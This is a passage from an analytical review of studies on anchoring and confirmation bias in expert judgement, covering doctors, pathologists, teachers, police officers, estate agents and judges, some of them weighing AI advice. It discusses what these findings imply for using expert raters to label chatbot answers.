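Written cases cannot show whether a biased judgement delays a real patient's diagnosis. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) looked for such delays in the records of emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They studied 108,019 visits between 2011 and 2018 by patients with known heart failure who came in short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs.

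Before the doctor sees the patient, a triage nurse records the reason for the visit, based on what the patient reports. The nurses usually wrote something like "shortness of breath". In 4.1 per cent of visits, they also mentioned heart failure. Every patient in the sample had heart failure, so the mention added little to what was already in the patient's record. The researchers compared each doctor's visits with and without the mention, adjusting for the patients' age, medical history and condition.

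| Outcome after adjustment | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Time from arrival to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes | +15.5 minutes (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
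| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

Doctors tested for an embolism about a third less often when the note mentioned heart failure. Ly and colleagues measured delay by comparing the rates of diagnosis in the emergency department and within 30 days (the last two rows). They assumed that an embolism missed in the emergency department would keep causing breathlessness until someone found it, so most missed cases would appear in the records within 30 days. If patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had fewer clots, both rates should have been lower for them. Only the emergency department's rate was lower, which suggests that clots were just as common in these patients but doctors found them later.

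The difference in testing rests on far more cases than the evidence of delay. About 4,400 visits had a note that mentioned heart failure, and doctors tested for an embolism in more than 350 of them. But they diagnosed one in the emergency department in only about two of the 4,400 visits (0.05 per cent, before adjustment). The 30-day comparison is also imprecise, because its interval includes a rate 0.15 percentage points lower for patients with the mention, a difference as large as the adjusted gap in the emergency department. It is therefore possible that these patients had slightly fewer clots and that their doctors missed none.

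Confounding is also possible because nobody assigned the notes at random. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had on average lived with it longer and been admitted for it more often, and fewer of them had a rapid pulse or an earlier clot. The researchers adjusted for these differences and found similar results in a smaller sample of closely matched patients. They could not adjust for signs missing from the data, such as swelling in both legs or coughing up blood. If nurses tended to write "heart failure" when both of a patient's legs were swollen, the doctors would have seen the same swelling and might have been right to test less.

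Ly and colleagues also suggest that patients may have told the nurse, and then the doctor, that their heart failure was causing their symptoms. In that case, what the patients said, rather than the note, influenced the doctors. This makes little difference to the question about raters, since the doctor still heard a claim about the cause before making a judgement.

The study's title attributes the pattern to anchoring, but the doctors ordered more tests for the suggested condition and fewer for its rival, as Martínez and Martínez would expect from confirmation bias. That interpretation is also uncertain. A low result on the blood test makes heart failure unlikely, so a doctor who orders it may be checking the suggestion as well as trying to confirm it.

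For the randomised trial in *How prior spectacle prescriptions shape diagnostic behavior*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) sent people trained to act as patients to opticians' clinics in Shaanxi province, China. The visitors brought no earlier prescription, a correct one or an incorrect one, and the researchers compared each optician's result with a prescription from an expert ophthalmologist. Opticians who saw an earlier prescription did fewer of the key tests, spent less time on the examination and were less accurate, especially when the prescription was wrong. Because the researchers randomly assigned the prescriptions, differences between patients cannot explain the results.

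The opticians may have copied the earlier prescription to save time rather than because it convinced them. Paid raters of any background could likewise save effort by accepting a prompt's premise instead of checking it. Many of the opticians may also have had less training than the term "domain expert" implies.

### What clinicians look for

If clinicians mostly look for evidence that supports a suggestion, what they gather will be one-sided even if they read it fairly. Mendel and colleagues (2011) tested this with psychiatrists, in an experiment summarised in *Experts’ Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests*. The case was written to lead the psychiatrists to diagnose depression, although the patient had Alzheimer's disease. They then saw 12 more pieces of information, six pointing to each disease, and chose which to read in detail.

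| Search | Share of psychiatrists | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly for depression, the initial diagnosis | 13% | 30% |
| Balanced | 44% | 53% |
| Mostly for Alzheimer's disease | 43% | 73% |

Most of these psychiatrists did not search for confirmation, but those who did were much more likely to keep the wrong diagnosis. All the psychiatrists whose final diagnosis was wrong proposed antidepressants instead of medication for Alzheimer's disease. How they searched may not have caused the difference in accuracy, though, because they chose their own search strategy. A psychiatrist who already doubted that the patient was depressed would have been more likely both to look for another explanation and to accept it.

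Confirming searches can explain only a minority of the errors. Based on the figures in the table, about 41 per cent of all the psychiatrists ended with the wrong diagnosis, and more than three-quarters of those had searched in a balanced way or mostly for evidence of Alzheimer's disease. They had looked at evidence against depression and still kept that diagnosis, or moved to another wrong one.

A much larger share of clinicians searched for confirmation in two experiments with licensed US psychologists, reported by Neal, MacLean and colleagues (2024) in *Confirmatory Information Seeking Is Robust in Psychologists' Diagnostic Reasoning*. The participants averaged 18 years of experience in the first experiment and 21 in the second. They read a short description of a man whose symptoms could fit either alcohol use disorder or antisocial personality disorder, a lasting pattern of disregard for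 other people's rights. They ranked four possible diagnoses, then chose one of two questions to test the diagnosis they had ranked first.

A psychologist who favoured the personality disorder could ask a confirming question, whether the man had shown such a pattern since at least the age of 15, or a disconfirming one, whether he had a substance use disorder that could explain his symptoms. In the first experiment, with 149 participants, 92 per cent of those who made the choice picked the confirming question. In the second, 131 psychologists made three such choices in a row. The share who picked the confirming question fell from 90 to 84 and then 77 per cent, and two-thirds picked it all three times.

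The two experiments also tested whether psychologists are swayed by information they read early. Half the participants read the symptoms in one order and half in the reverse order. The order made no significant difference in the first experiment. In the second, the odds of initially diagnosing the personality disorder rather than the alcohol disorder were 2.4 times higher when a short temper came first instead of alcohol use. But the wording changed along with the order, from "heavy daily use" to "a pattern of using", so the weaker wording may explain some or all of the difference. Whether a court or an employer had referred the man made no significant difference.

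The gap between the 13 per cent of psychiatrists and about 90 per cent of psychologists who sought confirming information probably owes much to the choices each group was given. The psychiatrists could combine items that pointed in different directions, and 44 per cent did so. Neal and colleagues made the psychologists choose between two questions and gave them no answer before the next choice. A psychologist who planned to ask the confirming question first and the other one later would have looked biased, although the two-thirds who never switched had three opportunities to do so.

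### When a confirming question is a good test

A question asked to confirm a diagnosis can also rule it out. Neal and colleagues accept that the confirming questions were relevant and rational to ask, but argue that the disconfirming ones were more informative because a single answer could show that the psychologist was considering the wrong diagnosis. This argument is doubtful for the personality disorder. The official criteria require the pattern of behaviour since the age of 15, so a clear "no" to the confirming question would rule the diagnosis out. A "yes" to the disconfirming question might not rule it out, because the researchers report that up to two-thirds of people with a substance use disorder may also meet the criteria for the personality disorder.

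A question's usefulness depends on how much its answer would differ if the diagnosis were right rather than wrong. Suppose a psychologist starts out 60 per cent sure (an invented figure) that the man has the personality disorder. The psychologist could read the disconfirming question as asking either whether substance use might contribute to the symptoms or whether it explains them completely.

| Question | Chance of "yes" if he has the disorder | Chance of "yes" if he doesn't | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" |
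|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has he behaved this way since 15? | 95% | 30% | 83% | 10% |
| Might substance use contribute? | 60% | 85% | 51% | 80% |
| Does substance use explain everything? | 10% | 90% | 14% | 93% |

The confirming question is clearly the better test on the looser reading, but the disconfirming question is slightly better on the stricter one. The case against the psychologists is stronger if they first diagnosed alcohol use disorder, because a "no" to their confirming question would not have ruled it out. That question was whether the man showed tolerance and withdrawal, which count towards the diagnosis but are not required for it.

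A confirming search is a mistake when it would probably succeed whether or not the belief was true. A rater who believes that amoxicillin makes the contraceptive pill less effective might search for reports of pregnancies during antibiotic treatment. The pill occasionally fails anyway, so such reports would exist even if amoxicillin had no effect, and finding some should hardly change her opinion. If she looks instead for studies that measured hormone levels during amoxicillin treatment, she may be hoping for a fall, but the results could prove her wrong. An audit that only classified searches as confirming or disconfirming would therefore misjudge some careful raters.

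### Counting biases after a mistake

Case reviews seem to show that bias is widespread in medicine. In *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, Croskerry and Campbell (2021) examined 30 emergency cases in which doctors had made a serious diagnostic error. They questioned the doctors in detail and identified 168 instances of bias, between five and six per case. Anchoring was the most common (16 instances), and confirmation bias was one of four biases with ten each. They found definite gaps in knowledge in only five cases. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) describes a similar study of patients who were moved to intensive care within 48 hours of admission to an ordinary ward. That study found confirmation bias in 55.6 per cent of such cases in 2020.

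Studying only cases that went wrong makes it impossible to tell whether doctors think the same way when they are right. If doctors settled on the first plausible diagnosis for 800 of 1,000 patients, considered alternatives for the other 200, and were wrong 10 per cent of the time in both groups, a review of the 100 errors would find that they had settled early in 80 of them. That would look like strong evidence against settling early, even though settling early did not make errors more likely.

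Hindsight makes the problem worse. A reviewer who knows that the patient had a clot in her lungs will see a slightly fast pulse as an obvious clue, and may conclude that the doctor ignored it because of anchoring. But when the doctor saw it, it was one of many minor findings, most of which meant nothing. More than one hundred cognitive biases have been identified in medicine, according to *Clarifying the muddle*, and a reviewer could apply several to the same decision. In an experiment by Zwaan and colleagues, cited by Martínez and Martínez, even specialists in diagnostic error often disagreed about which biases a case contained.

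Croskerry and Campbell acknowledge that nobody can observe a bias directly, and they describe every bias they identified as "probable". They argue that hindsight need not distort a review if the reviewers assess the facts objectively. Their interviews gave them more detail than a chart would, but the doctors also knew by then that they had been wrong.

Their comparison between bias and ignorance is weaker still, because they counted probable biases but only definite gaps in knowledge. They could also count one decision as several biases. These counts cannot show that bias causes more errors than missing knowledge, so they add little to the argument that expertise would leave most of raters' mistakes uncorrected. A developer who investigated only incorrect labels would have the same difficulty, and would need to examine a random sample of correct labels in the same way, ideally with reviewers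 who did not know which labels were correct.

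## Experiments in which experts judge machine advice

Unlike a peer reviewer, someone rating chatbot answers has to judge the conclusion itself. So does a doctor who uses diagnostic software. She has an opinion about the case, sees the software's suggestion, and then accepts it, rejects it or says how far she trusts it. Researchers often know the correct answer in such cases, so they can count how often experts accept bad advice. In several experiments they also recorded each expert's own judgement before showing her the advice, so they could tell whether the advice matched what she already believed.

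An expert judging machine advice may show automation bias as well as confirmation bias. Automation bias is accepting the machine's output too readily, whatever she thought beforehand. When the machine disagrees with her, it leads her to abandon her own answer, whereas confirmation bias leads her to keep it.

### Mistakes that the machine repeats

Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, names three ways in which a doctor with an AI adviser can end up wrong.

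| Doctor's first diagnosis | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No error likely | False conflict: she may give up a correct diagnosis |
| Wrong | True conflict: she may keep a wrong diagnosis | False confirmation: the advice makes the same mistake |

In false confirmation, the AI agrees with the doctor's wrong answer, so both biases favour that answer and no disagreement prompts the doctor to look again. Rosenbacke asked eleven physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice and an explanation. They made 330 diagnoses. False confirmation accounted for more than two-thirds of the errors, and in those cases the physicians seemed to trust both kinds of advice blindly.

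That proportion doesn't measure the harm done by the AI, because the physicians had already made these mistakes and most would presumably have kept them without advice. Overall, the advice slightly improved their accuracy. To find out whether false confirmation does harm, a researcher would need to know how many physicians would have corrected a wrong diagnosis without the advice.

Rosenbacke also reanalysed 4,512 diagnoses of possible melanoma by 109 clinicians. The advice helped them correct some mistakes, but new false-conflict errors cancelled most of the gain, especially among the most experienced clinicians. This could happen even if experienced clinicians were no easier to mislead, because they have more correct diagnoses to lose. In a hypothetical example, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, its errors are independent of the clinicians', and every clinician adopts its answer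 in 30 per cent of disagreements. Over 1,000 cases, a clinician who is right 85 per cent of the time would correct 36 errors and make 51 new ones, while one who is right 65 per cent of the time would correct 84 and make 39.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) studied false confirmation with a numerical task. Pathologists often estimate by eye the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. If they overestimate it, a laboratory may run a genetic test on a sample with too little tumour DNA and get a false negative. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff, and more than half had over 15 years' experience.

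Each participant estimated the percentage in 20 images without AI assistance. Two weeks later, they estimated it again for the same images with a real AI model's prediction on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made sizeable errors on the rest. Participants could also display coloured dots showing which cells the model had counted as tumour.

The main analysis covered 216 cases in which the final estimate was more than five percentage points from the truth, and in which the pathologist's first estimate, the AI's prediction and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. For each extra point between the AI's prediction and the pathologist's first estimate, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's (standard error 0.03). A pathologist who first said 30 per cent and then saw a prediction of 50 would therefore finish at about 38. (With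 the differences defined as the article prints them, the slope should be negative, so the analysis presumably reversed one of them.)

A pathologist who always moved 39 per cent of the way towards the AI's number, however far away it was, would produce the same slope, so this slope alone is not evidence of confirmation bias. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge this. The slope was also 0.52 in the 203 cases where the final estimate was accurate, so it is not specific to shared mistakes.

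They therefore ran a second analysis on cases where the first and final estimates were both wrong by more than five points. They modelled the final estimate as a weighted combination of the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's prediction, separately for close and distant predictions.

| | AI within 15 points of the first estimate | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 78 | 139 |
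| Weight on the pathologist's first estimate (standard error) | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.47 (0.05) |
| Weight on the AI's prediction (standard error) | 0.60 (0.17) | 0.43 (0.06) |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The pathologists seem to have given the AI more weight when its prediction was close to their own view, as confirmation bias would lead one to expect. But the weights for close predictions are imprecise. The weight on the AI was 0.17 higher for close predictions, and the standard errors imply a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.18 to 0.52 if the two groups are treated as independent, so the data are compatible with equal weights. Rosbach and colleagues report no test of the difference.

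The choice of cases may also have exaggerated the difference. If the true figure is 50 per cent and a pathologist raises her estimate from 30 to match the AI's prediction of 50, her final estimate is correct and the analysis excludes the case. If she raises it only to 35, the analysis includes the case. The analysis therefore leaves out many cases in which pathologists accepted correct advice that was far from their first estimate. It leaves out few in which they accepted close advice, because it included close predictions only when they were wrong.

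There are also good reasons to give distant advice less weight. This AI sometimes failed badly, and a prediction far from a competent pathologist's own estimate is more likely to be one of those failures. The pathologist could check by looking at the coloured dots, and would be right to ignore the prediction if the dots covered cells that were plainly not tumour.

Pathologists' confidence was 0.63 points higher when the AI's answer was close to their own. Rosbach and colleagues attribute this to false reinforcement, but easy images could also explain it, because pathologists are likely to feel confident and to agree with the AI on those. The participants also rated their confidence when they worked alone, so comparing each person's two ratings for the same image would show whether the AI's agreement had raised their confidence.

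### The effect of a countdown

Half the estimates in each round had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred when three-quarters of the time had gone. The slope fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it, although Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, because people in a hurry tend to fall back on what they already believe. Across all 560 cases, average reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 with the countdown, a statistically significant increase, but confidence hardly changed.

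The researchers suggest that automation bias displaced confirmation bias when time was short. But the lower slope and the higher reliance could be the same change measured twice. If a pathologist always moves a fixed share of the way to the AI's number, the slope is one minus that share, so a fall from 0.65 to 0.56 means the share rose from 35 to 44 per cent. Pathologists who relied more on all advice, without treating agreement any differently, would produce both results.

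### Trust in advice that matches

Trust ratings are clearer evidence than the pathologists' weights that experts favour advice matching their own views. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave written cases to mental-health professionals and to psychology students who knew assessment and triage procedures well. A mock AI system then recommended how to assess and prioritise the patients. Participants trusted and accepted its recommendations more when they matched the participants' initial diagnoses.

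Acceptance is weak evidence of bias here, because a psychologist who accepts a recommendation identical to her own diagnosis hasn't deferred to it. The higher trust and the role of expertise are more interesting. Participants who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their own judgement.

Such scepticism can be justified. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the psychologist's. A psychologist who is right 90 per cent of the time will be right in 69 per cent of disagreements with the AI and should usually keep her own view. A colleague who is right 70 per cent of the time will be right in only 37 per cent and should usually switch. But Bashkirova and Krpan measured how much expertise people claimed, which may reflect their confidence more than their accuracy. If confident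 raters treat answers the same way, choosing those who consider themselves most expert would strengthen self-agreement in the labels.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers on a task that looks more like preference labelling, because it offered two options. Officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing, and chose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of them. In the robbery, for instance, one location was near a motorway entrance, and officers had said in interviews that such robbers usually escape by motorway.

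On a seven-point scale, the officers trusted recommendations that fitted this professional knowledge 0.38 points more (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). A short explanation made no significant difference. Each additional point of trust multiplied the odds of following the advice by about 1.3, though the confidence interval runs from barely above 1 to 1.6.

Average trust in the recommendations that went against professional knowledge was still 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, above the middle of the scale. Selten and colleagues' conclusion that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought is therefore too strong. The interviews also established what officers in general would expect, not what each participant thought. A fifth group chose between the locations without any recommendation, which could have shown what officers preferred unaided, but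 the researchers left it out because it did not test their hypotheses. The scenarios also had no known right answer, so trusting the advice to wait at the motorway is good judgement if robbers do usually take it.

### When experts accept too much

Some of the best evidence of excessive trust in machines comes from teachers who check automated marks. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw a version with four of the five answers correct, which deserved 8, while others saw one with only one correct, which deserved 2. The teachers had a checklist showing which answers were right. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a human colleague or an AI system, then asked the teachers what mark they would give.

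| Mark already given | Average error after review, "human" mark | Average error after review, "AI" mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers were worse at correcting a harsh mark when they thought it came from an AI. For lenient marks, the AI label made no clear difference, although the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

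The suggested mark may have mattered more than its source. Even when teachers were told it came from a colleague, they left nearly half of the harsh mark's three-point error uncorrected, despite having the checklist. This could be anchoring, but no group marked the exercise without a suggestion, and some teachers may have thought the exercise deserved less than 8. Goulas and colleagues also did not ask for the teachers' own marks first, so their experiment cannot show whether teachers accepted the suggested mark because it matched their first impression.

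The explanation for the AI's influence is also uncertain. In the researchers' analysis, the teachers' belief in the AI's ability accounts for most of the AI's effect on harsh marks. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both scenarios. They gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so their decisions may have influenced the ratings.

### What decides which bias appears

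The timing of machine advice probably affects how experts use it. The psychologists and pathologists formed their own view before seeing the advice and so had a position to defend, whereas the teachers saw the mark from the start. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje varied the timing directly in a task where people compared faces. Delaying the AI's advice, and showing it only in some cases, reduced overreliance, but people also ignored correct advice more often. Asking raters for their own answer first might similarly make them less likely to adopt the machine's mistakes, but also less willing to correct their own.

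Expertise has less consistent effects. Psychologists who claimed more expertise resisted contrary advice, while HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that non-experts judging images of moles tended to defer to the AI. Among the Greek teachers, however, the AI label clearly affected those with postgraduate degrees, while the researchers detected no effect on those without. Some of the differences between groups were too imprecise to be certain. Teachers who felt confident with technology also deferred more. The most important factor may be how an expert's confidence in her own judgement compares with her confidence in the machine, and training can raise either.

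Experience with a particular machine should affect that balance. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias appears mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, such as aviation. The officers in their study had no such history with the mock system. As AI systems become more accurate, experts may find it harder to stay alert to the mistakes that remain.

Radiologists may rely too little on AI more often than they rely on it too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The title of *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, a study of radiologists and novices, states a similar conclusion. But clinicians can also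 follow a bad model. Michigan Engineering reports that biased AI models seriously reduced clinicians' performance, and that explanations showing that the models used irrelevant information did not help them recover.

### How much agreement is worth

An expert who becomes more confident when a machine agrees with her may be reasoning well. If two judges are each right more often than not, and their errors are at least partly independent, their agreement is evidence that they are right. Kempt and Nagel proposed using AI as a doctor's second opinion, with further attention needed only if the AI clearly disagreed with the doctor. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, objected that this would let false confirmation pass unnoticed.

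Agreement between two judges is stronger evidence that they are right when they share fewer mistakes. Suppose an expert and an AI system each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each get 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, the AI will also be wrong on 20 per cent of the expert's 20 errors, or four questions, on average.

| Share of the expert's errors that the AI also makes | Both wrong | Both right | How often they agree | Chance they are right when they agree |
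|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 4 | 64 | 68% | 94% |
| 60% | 12 | 72 | 84% | 86% |
| 100% | 20 | 80 | 100% | 80% |

If an expert and an AI make independent errors, the AI's agreement should raise the expert's confidence from 80 to 94 per cent. If the AI shares 60 per cent of her errors, agreement should raise it only to 86 per cent, and if it shares all of them, agreement should not change her confidence. Sharing more errors also makes agreement more frequent, so an expert might trust a system more because it nearly always agrees with her, when she should wonder whether they learned the same mistakes.

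The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did not allow for this and treated the AI's predictions as statistically independent of their own information. In the middle row of the table, an expert who did the same would be 94 per cent sure of answers that were right 86 per cent of the time. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people agreed more often with an AI that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate one that made other kinds, even though agreement from the first AI is probably weaker evidence that an answer is right.

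Language models are likely to share many of an expert's mistakes, because they learn from human writing, including textbooks and professional advice. For example, a doctor who learned that amoxicillin weakens the contraceptive pill might read a user's question that assumes this and a chatbot's answer that accepts it. The doctor, the user's leaflet and the model's training text may all have got the claim from the same outdated guidance, in which case their agreement is worth no more than a single source. The averages in the table also hide such questions, because an AI could share few of an expert's errors overall but nearly all of them on the topics where her profession is out of date.

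### From accepting advice to choosing an answer

An expert who receives advice can always keep her own judgement, which gives her a default to defend, whereas a rater usually has to choose between two answers that somebody else wrote. The rater may therefore feel less need to be consistent with what she thought earlier.

Automation bias and confirmation bias should affect pairwise preference data differently. If a machine wrote both answers, an expert's general trust in machines largely cancels out, as general harshness does. Her preference for answers that match her own belief doesn't cancel out, because it usually helps one answer more than the other. Confirmation bias is therefore the greater concern for these data, even though the evidence for it from the pathologists is weaker than Rosbach and colleagues suggest. Automation bias would matter more if the expert were correcting labels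 that a machine had drafted.

None of these experiments measures the strength of self-agreement in a form that a developer could use in a model of raters' choices. The pathologists' weights measure how far an estimate moved, and the police officers' ratings measure trust in one recommendation. Researchers could come closer by asking pathologists to record an estimate and, some weeks later, to choose between two AI-written reports. One report's figure would be too high and the other's too low by the same amount. The researchers would add the same flaw, such as a missing warning about sample quality, to one of the reports at random. A pathologist would naturally prefer the figure nearer her own because she believes it is more accurate. If she also judged the flaw less serious when it appeared in that report, that would show agreement bias.

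## Studies that give experts and lay people the same task

Most of the experiments described so far tested only experts. If one shows that pharmacists have a bias, a developer still can't predict the effect of replacing crowdworkers with pharmacists, because crowdworkers might have more or less of the same bias. Only a few studies gave experts and lay people the same task, and not all of those tested whether the two groups differed.

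That test matters because analysing each group separately can mislead. In an invented example, a false claim shifts lay people's ratings by 10 points and experts' ratings by 6, each with a standard error of 4. The shift is statistically significant only among lay people, which could be mistaken for proof that expertise protects against bias. But the difference between the groups is 4 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −7 to 15, so experts could be the more biased group.

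### Anchoring on a number

In the best-known comparison, Northcraft and Neale (1987) took estate agents and students around a house that was for sale and asked them to value it. Participants received the same information about the house except for its asking price, which the researchers varied. The anchoring index is the difference between the average valuations at two asking prices, divided by the difference between those prices. It is zero if people ignore the asking price and 100 per cent if their valuations change by as much as it does.

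Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) puts the index at 41 per cent for the agents and 48 per cent for the students. At those rates, a $20,000 higher asking price would raise the agents' valuations by about $8,200 and the students' by about $9,600. Kahneman gives no test of the difference between the groups, and it is too small to be good evidence that the agents were more resistant. A clearer difference was that the students admitted the asking price had influenced them, while the agents denied it.

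It is sensible to rely somewhat on an asking price, because the seller may know things about the house that a visitor can't see. But agents who know the local market should need that clue less than students do, so their index should have been clearly lower, even though the two were similar. A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 67 per cent among estate agents. The properties and prices differed, so the two figures don't show that agents have become more susceptible to anchoring.

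Finance professionals did better in *How Much Does Expertise Reduce Behavioral Biases?* (Kaustia, Alho and Puttonen, 2008), which surveyed 300 Scandinavian professionals and 213 university students about the long-term returns they expected from stocks. In three experiments, the researchers varied the background information that participants saw first. It had a very large effect on the students and a much smaller one on the professionals. With samples this large, a large difference between the groups is probably not due to chance, although finding a significant effect in each group doesn't test that difference.

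The professionals' remaining bias was large enough to matter economically, even among the more experienced. They were also unaware that historical returns had influenced their expectations. Like the estate agents, they would not have reported their own bias reliably, so a developer can't find out whether an expert rater has anchored on a prompt by asking her.

Professionals differ from students in age, income and much else besides knowledge, so a difference in anchoring between them may not be due to knowledge. Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann (2013), in *Knowledge matters*, partly avoided this problem by asking people from the United States and India about both countries. Participants tended to anchor less when the question concerned their own country. A general difference in ability or carefulness cannot explain this pattern, because each group was better informed on half the questions.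 In another of their studies, people with more knowledge anchored less, whether the researchers used participants' own ratings of their knowledge or an objective measure.

Training people from scratch provides an even cleaner comparison. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* describes two preregistered experiments, with 567 participants in total, in which researchers trained only some participants in a visual estimation task. Across the experiments, the trained group anchored less. The training itself must have caused the difference, but these "experts" had learned one narrow skill in a laboratory, whereas a pharmacist has years of practice and a professional reputation to protect.

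The largest review, Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 results and found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, a random person who has seen a high anchor will give a higher estimate than a random person who has seen a low one about 72 per cent of the time. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, but a user's claim about a drug usually isn't random. The review is less informative about expertise than its size suggests. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, listed knowledge among the things that reduce anchoring, but the published abstract doesn't.

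The earlier version included a new experiment with 1,968 people, which *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports in more detail. Participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable anchored less. The experiment didn't randomly assign knowledge, so another difference between participants could explain the result, and they may have misjudged how much they knew.

Measurement problems may also hide part of the effect of knowledge on anchoring. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, by Röseler, Weber and colleagues, reports that anchoring tasks do not reliably measure how susceptible a particular person is. Unreliable scores tend to weaken correlations, so a study that finds no link between knowledge and anchoring may have missed a real one.

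Knowledge probably helps most when it includes the range of plausible values. Someone who knows that family houses in a town sell for $200,000 to $300,000 can dismiss an asking price of $500,000, which they couldn't do if they knew only that one house is nicer than its neighbours. A pharmacist might know that rifampicin affects the contraceptive pill more than amoxicillin does, but have no figure for checking a user's claim that amoxicillin halves the pill's protection.

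Experts may also react differently from lay people to the precision of a claim. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* summarises earlier findings that more precise prices pull amateurs' estimates more strongly but can backfire with experts when the precision is extreme. An asking price of €978,781.63 might impress an amateur but make an estate agent suspicious. If this carries over to medicine, a user who says that amoxicillin cuts the contraceptive pill's protection by "48.7 per cent" rather than "about half" might seem more credible to a crowdworker but less credible to a pharmacist.

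### Political values inside and outside the law

The strongest evidence that professional training can protect against bias comes from law. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) compared 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They measured each person's cultural values, such as a preference for hierarchy or equality, then asked everyone to apply ambiguous laws to invented cases.

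In one case, participants had to decide whether people who left water containers in a desert had broken a law against littering. The researchers varied who the defendants were so that their cause would appeal to people with different values. A participant's sympathy for the defendants shouldn't affect whether a water container counts as litter.

The public's answers varied with their cultural values, but the judges' and lawyers' answers did not. The law students were only modestly less biased than the public. The researchers also compared several hypotheses about how the groups would differ, instead of inferring a difference from a significant effect in one group and none in another. The results best supported the view that legal training and experience protect people from this bias, but only when they reason about law.

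On disputed issues outside law, such as climate change and the legalisation of cannabis, the judges' cultural values divided them much as they divided the public. This makes it unlikely that the judges gave impartial legal answers only because they are unusually calm or have few political opinions. They didn't seem to rely on those opinions when they answered the legal problems.

A sample of 253 judges could still miss a small effect. The laws were also ambiguous, so the judges may have agreed because they had learned the same conventions, whether or not their answers were right.

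The experiment also tested only one kind of belief. Legal training teaches people to ignore a defendant's politics. In Mahoney's experiment, by contrast, the belief that seemed to influence the behaviourists was one that their field promoted. Doebel and Hassani's psychological scientists likewise relied on their beliefs about a hypothesis more than undergraduates did. Professional training may therefore keep a rater's outside loyalties out of her judgements while strengthening the influence of what her profession taught her.

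The law students had some legal knowledge but much less practice than lawyers, and they still showed most of the public's bias. Datasets that recruit specialists by degree alone may therefore recruit people with much of this bias. The lawyers may have been less biased because of their practice, their longer education, or the fact that people unsuited to legal work had left the profession.

### Why education can widen disagreement

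Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) seem to have found the opposite. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, they used the General Social Survey, a large, representative survey of Americans, to test whether people with more education and scientific knowledge were less divided by politics and religion on six scientific subjects.

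Beliefs about stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution varied with both politics and religion, and beliefs about climate change varied with politics. On all four topics, the gap between the opposing sides was wider among people with more education, more scientific education or greater scientific literacy. Beliefs about nanotechnology and genetically modified food showed little sign of political or religious division.

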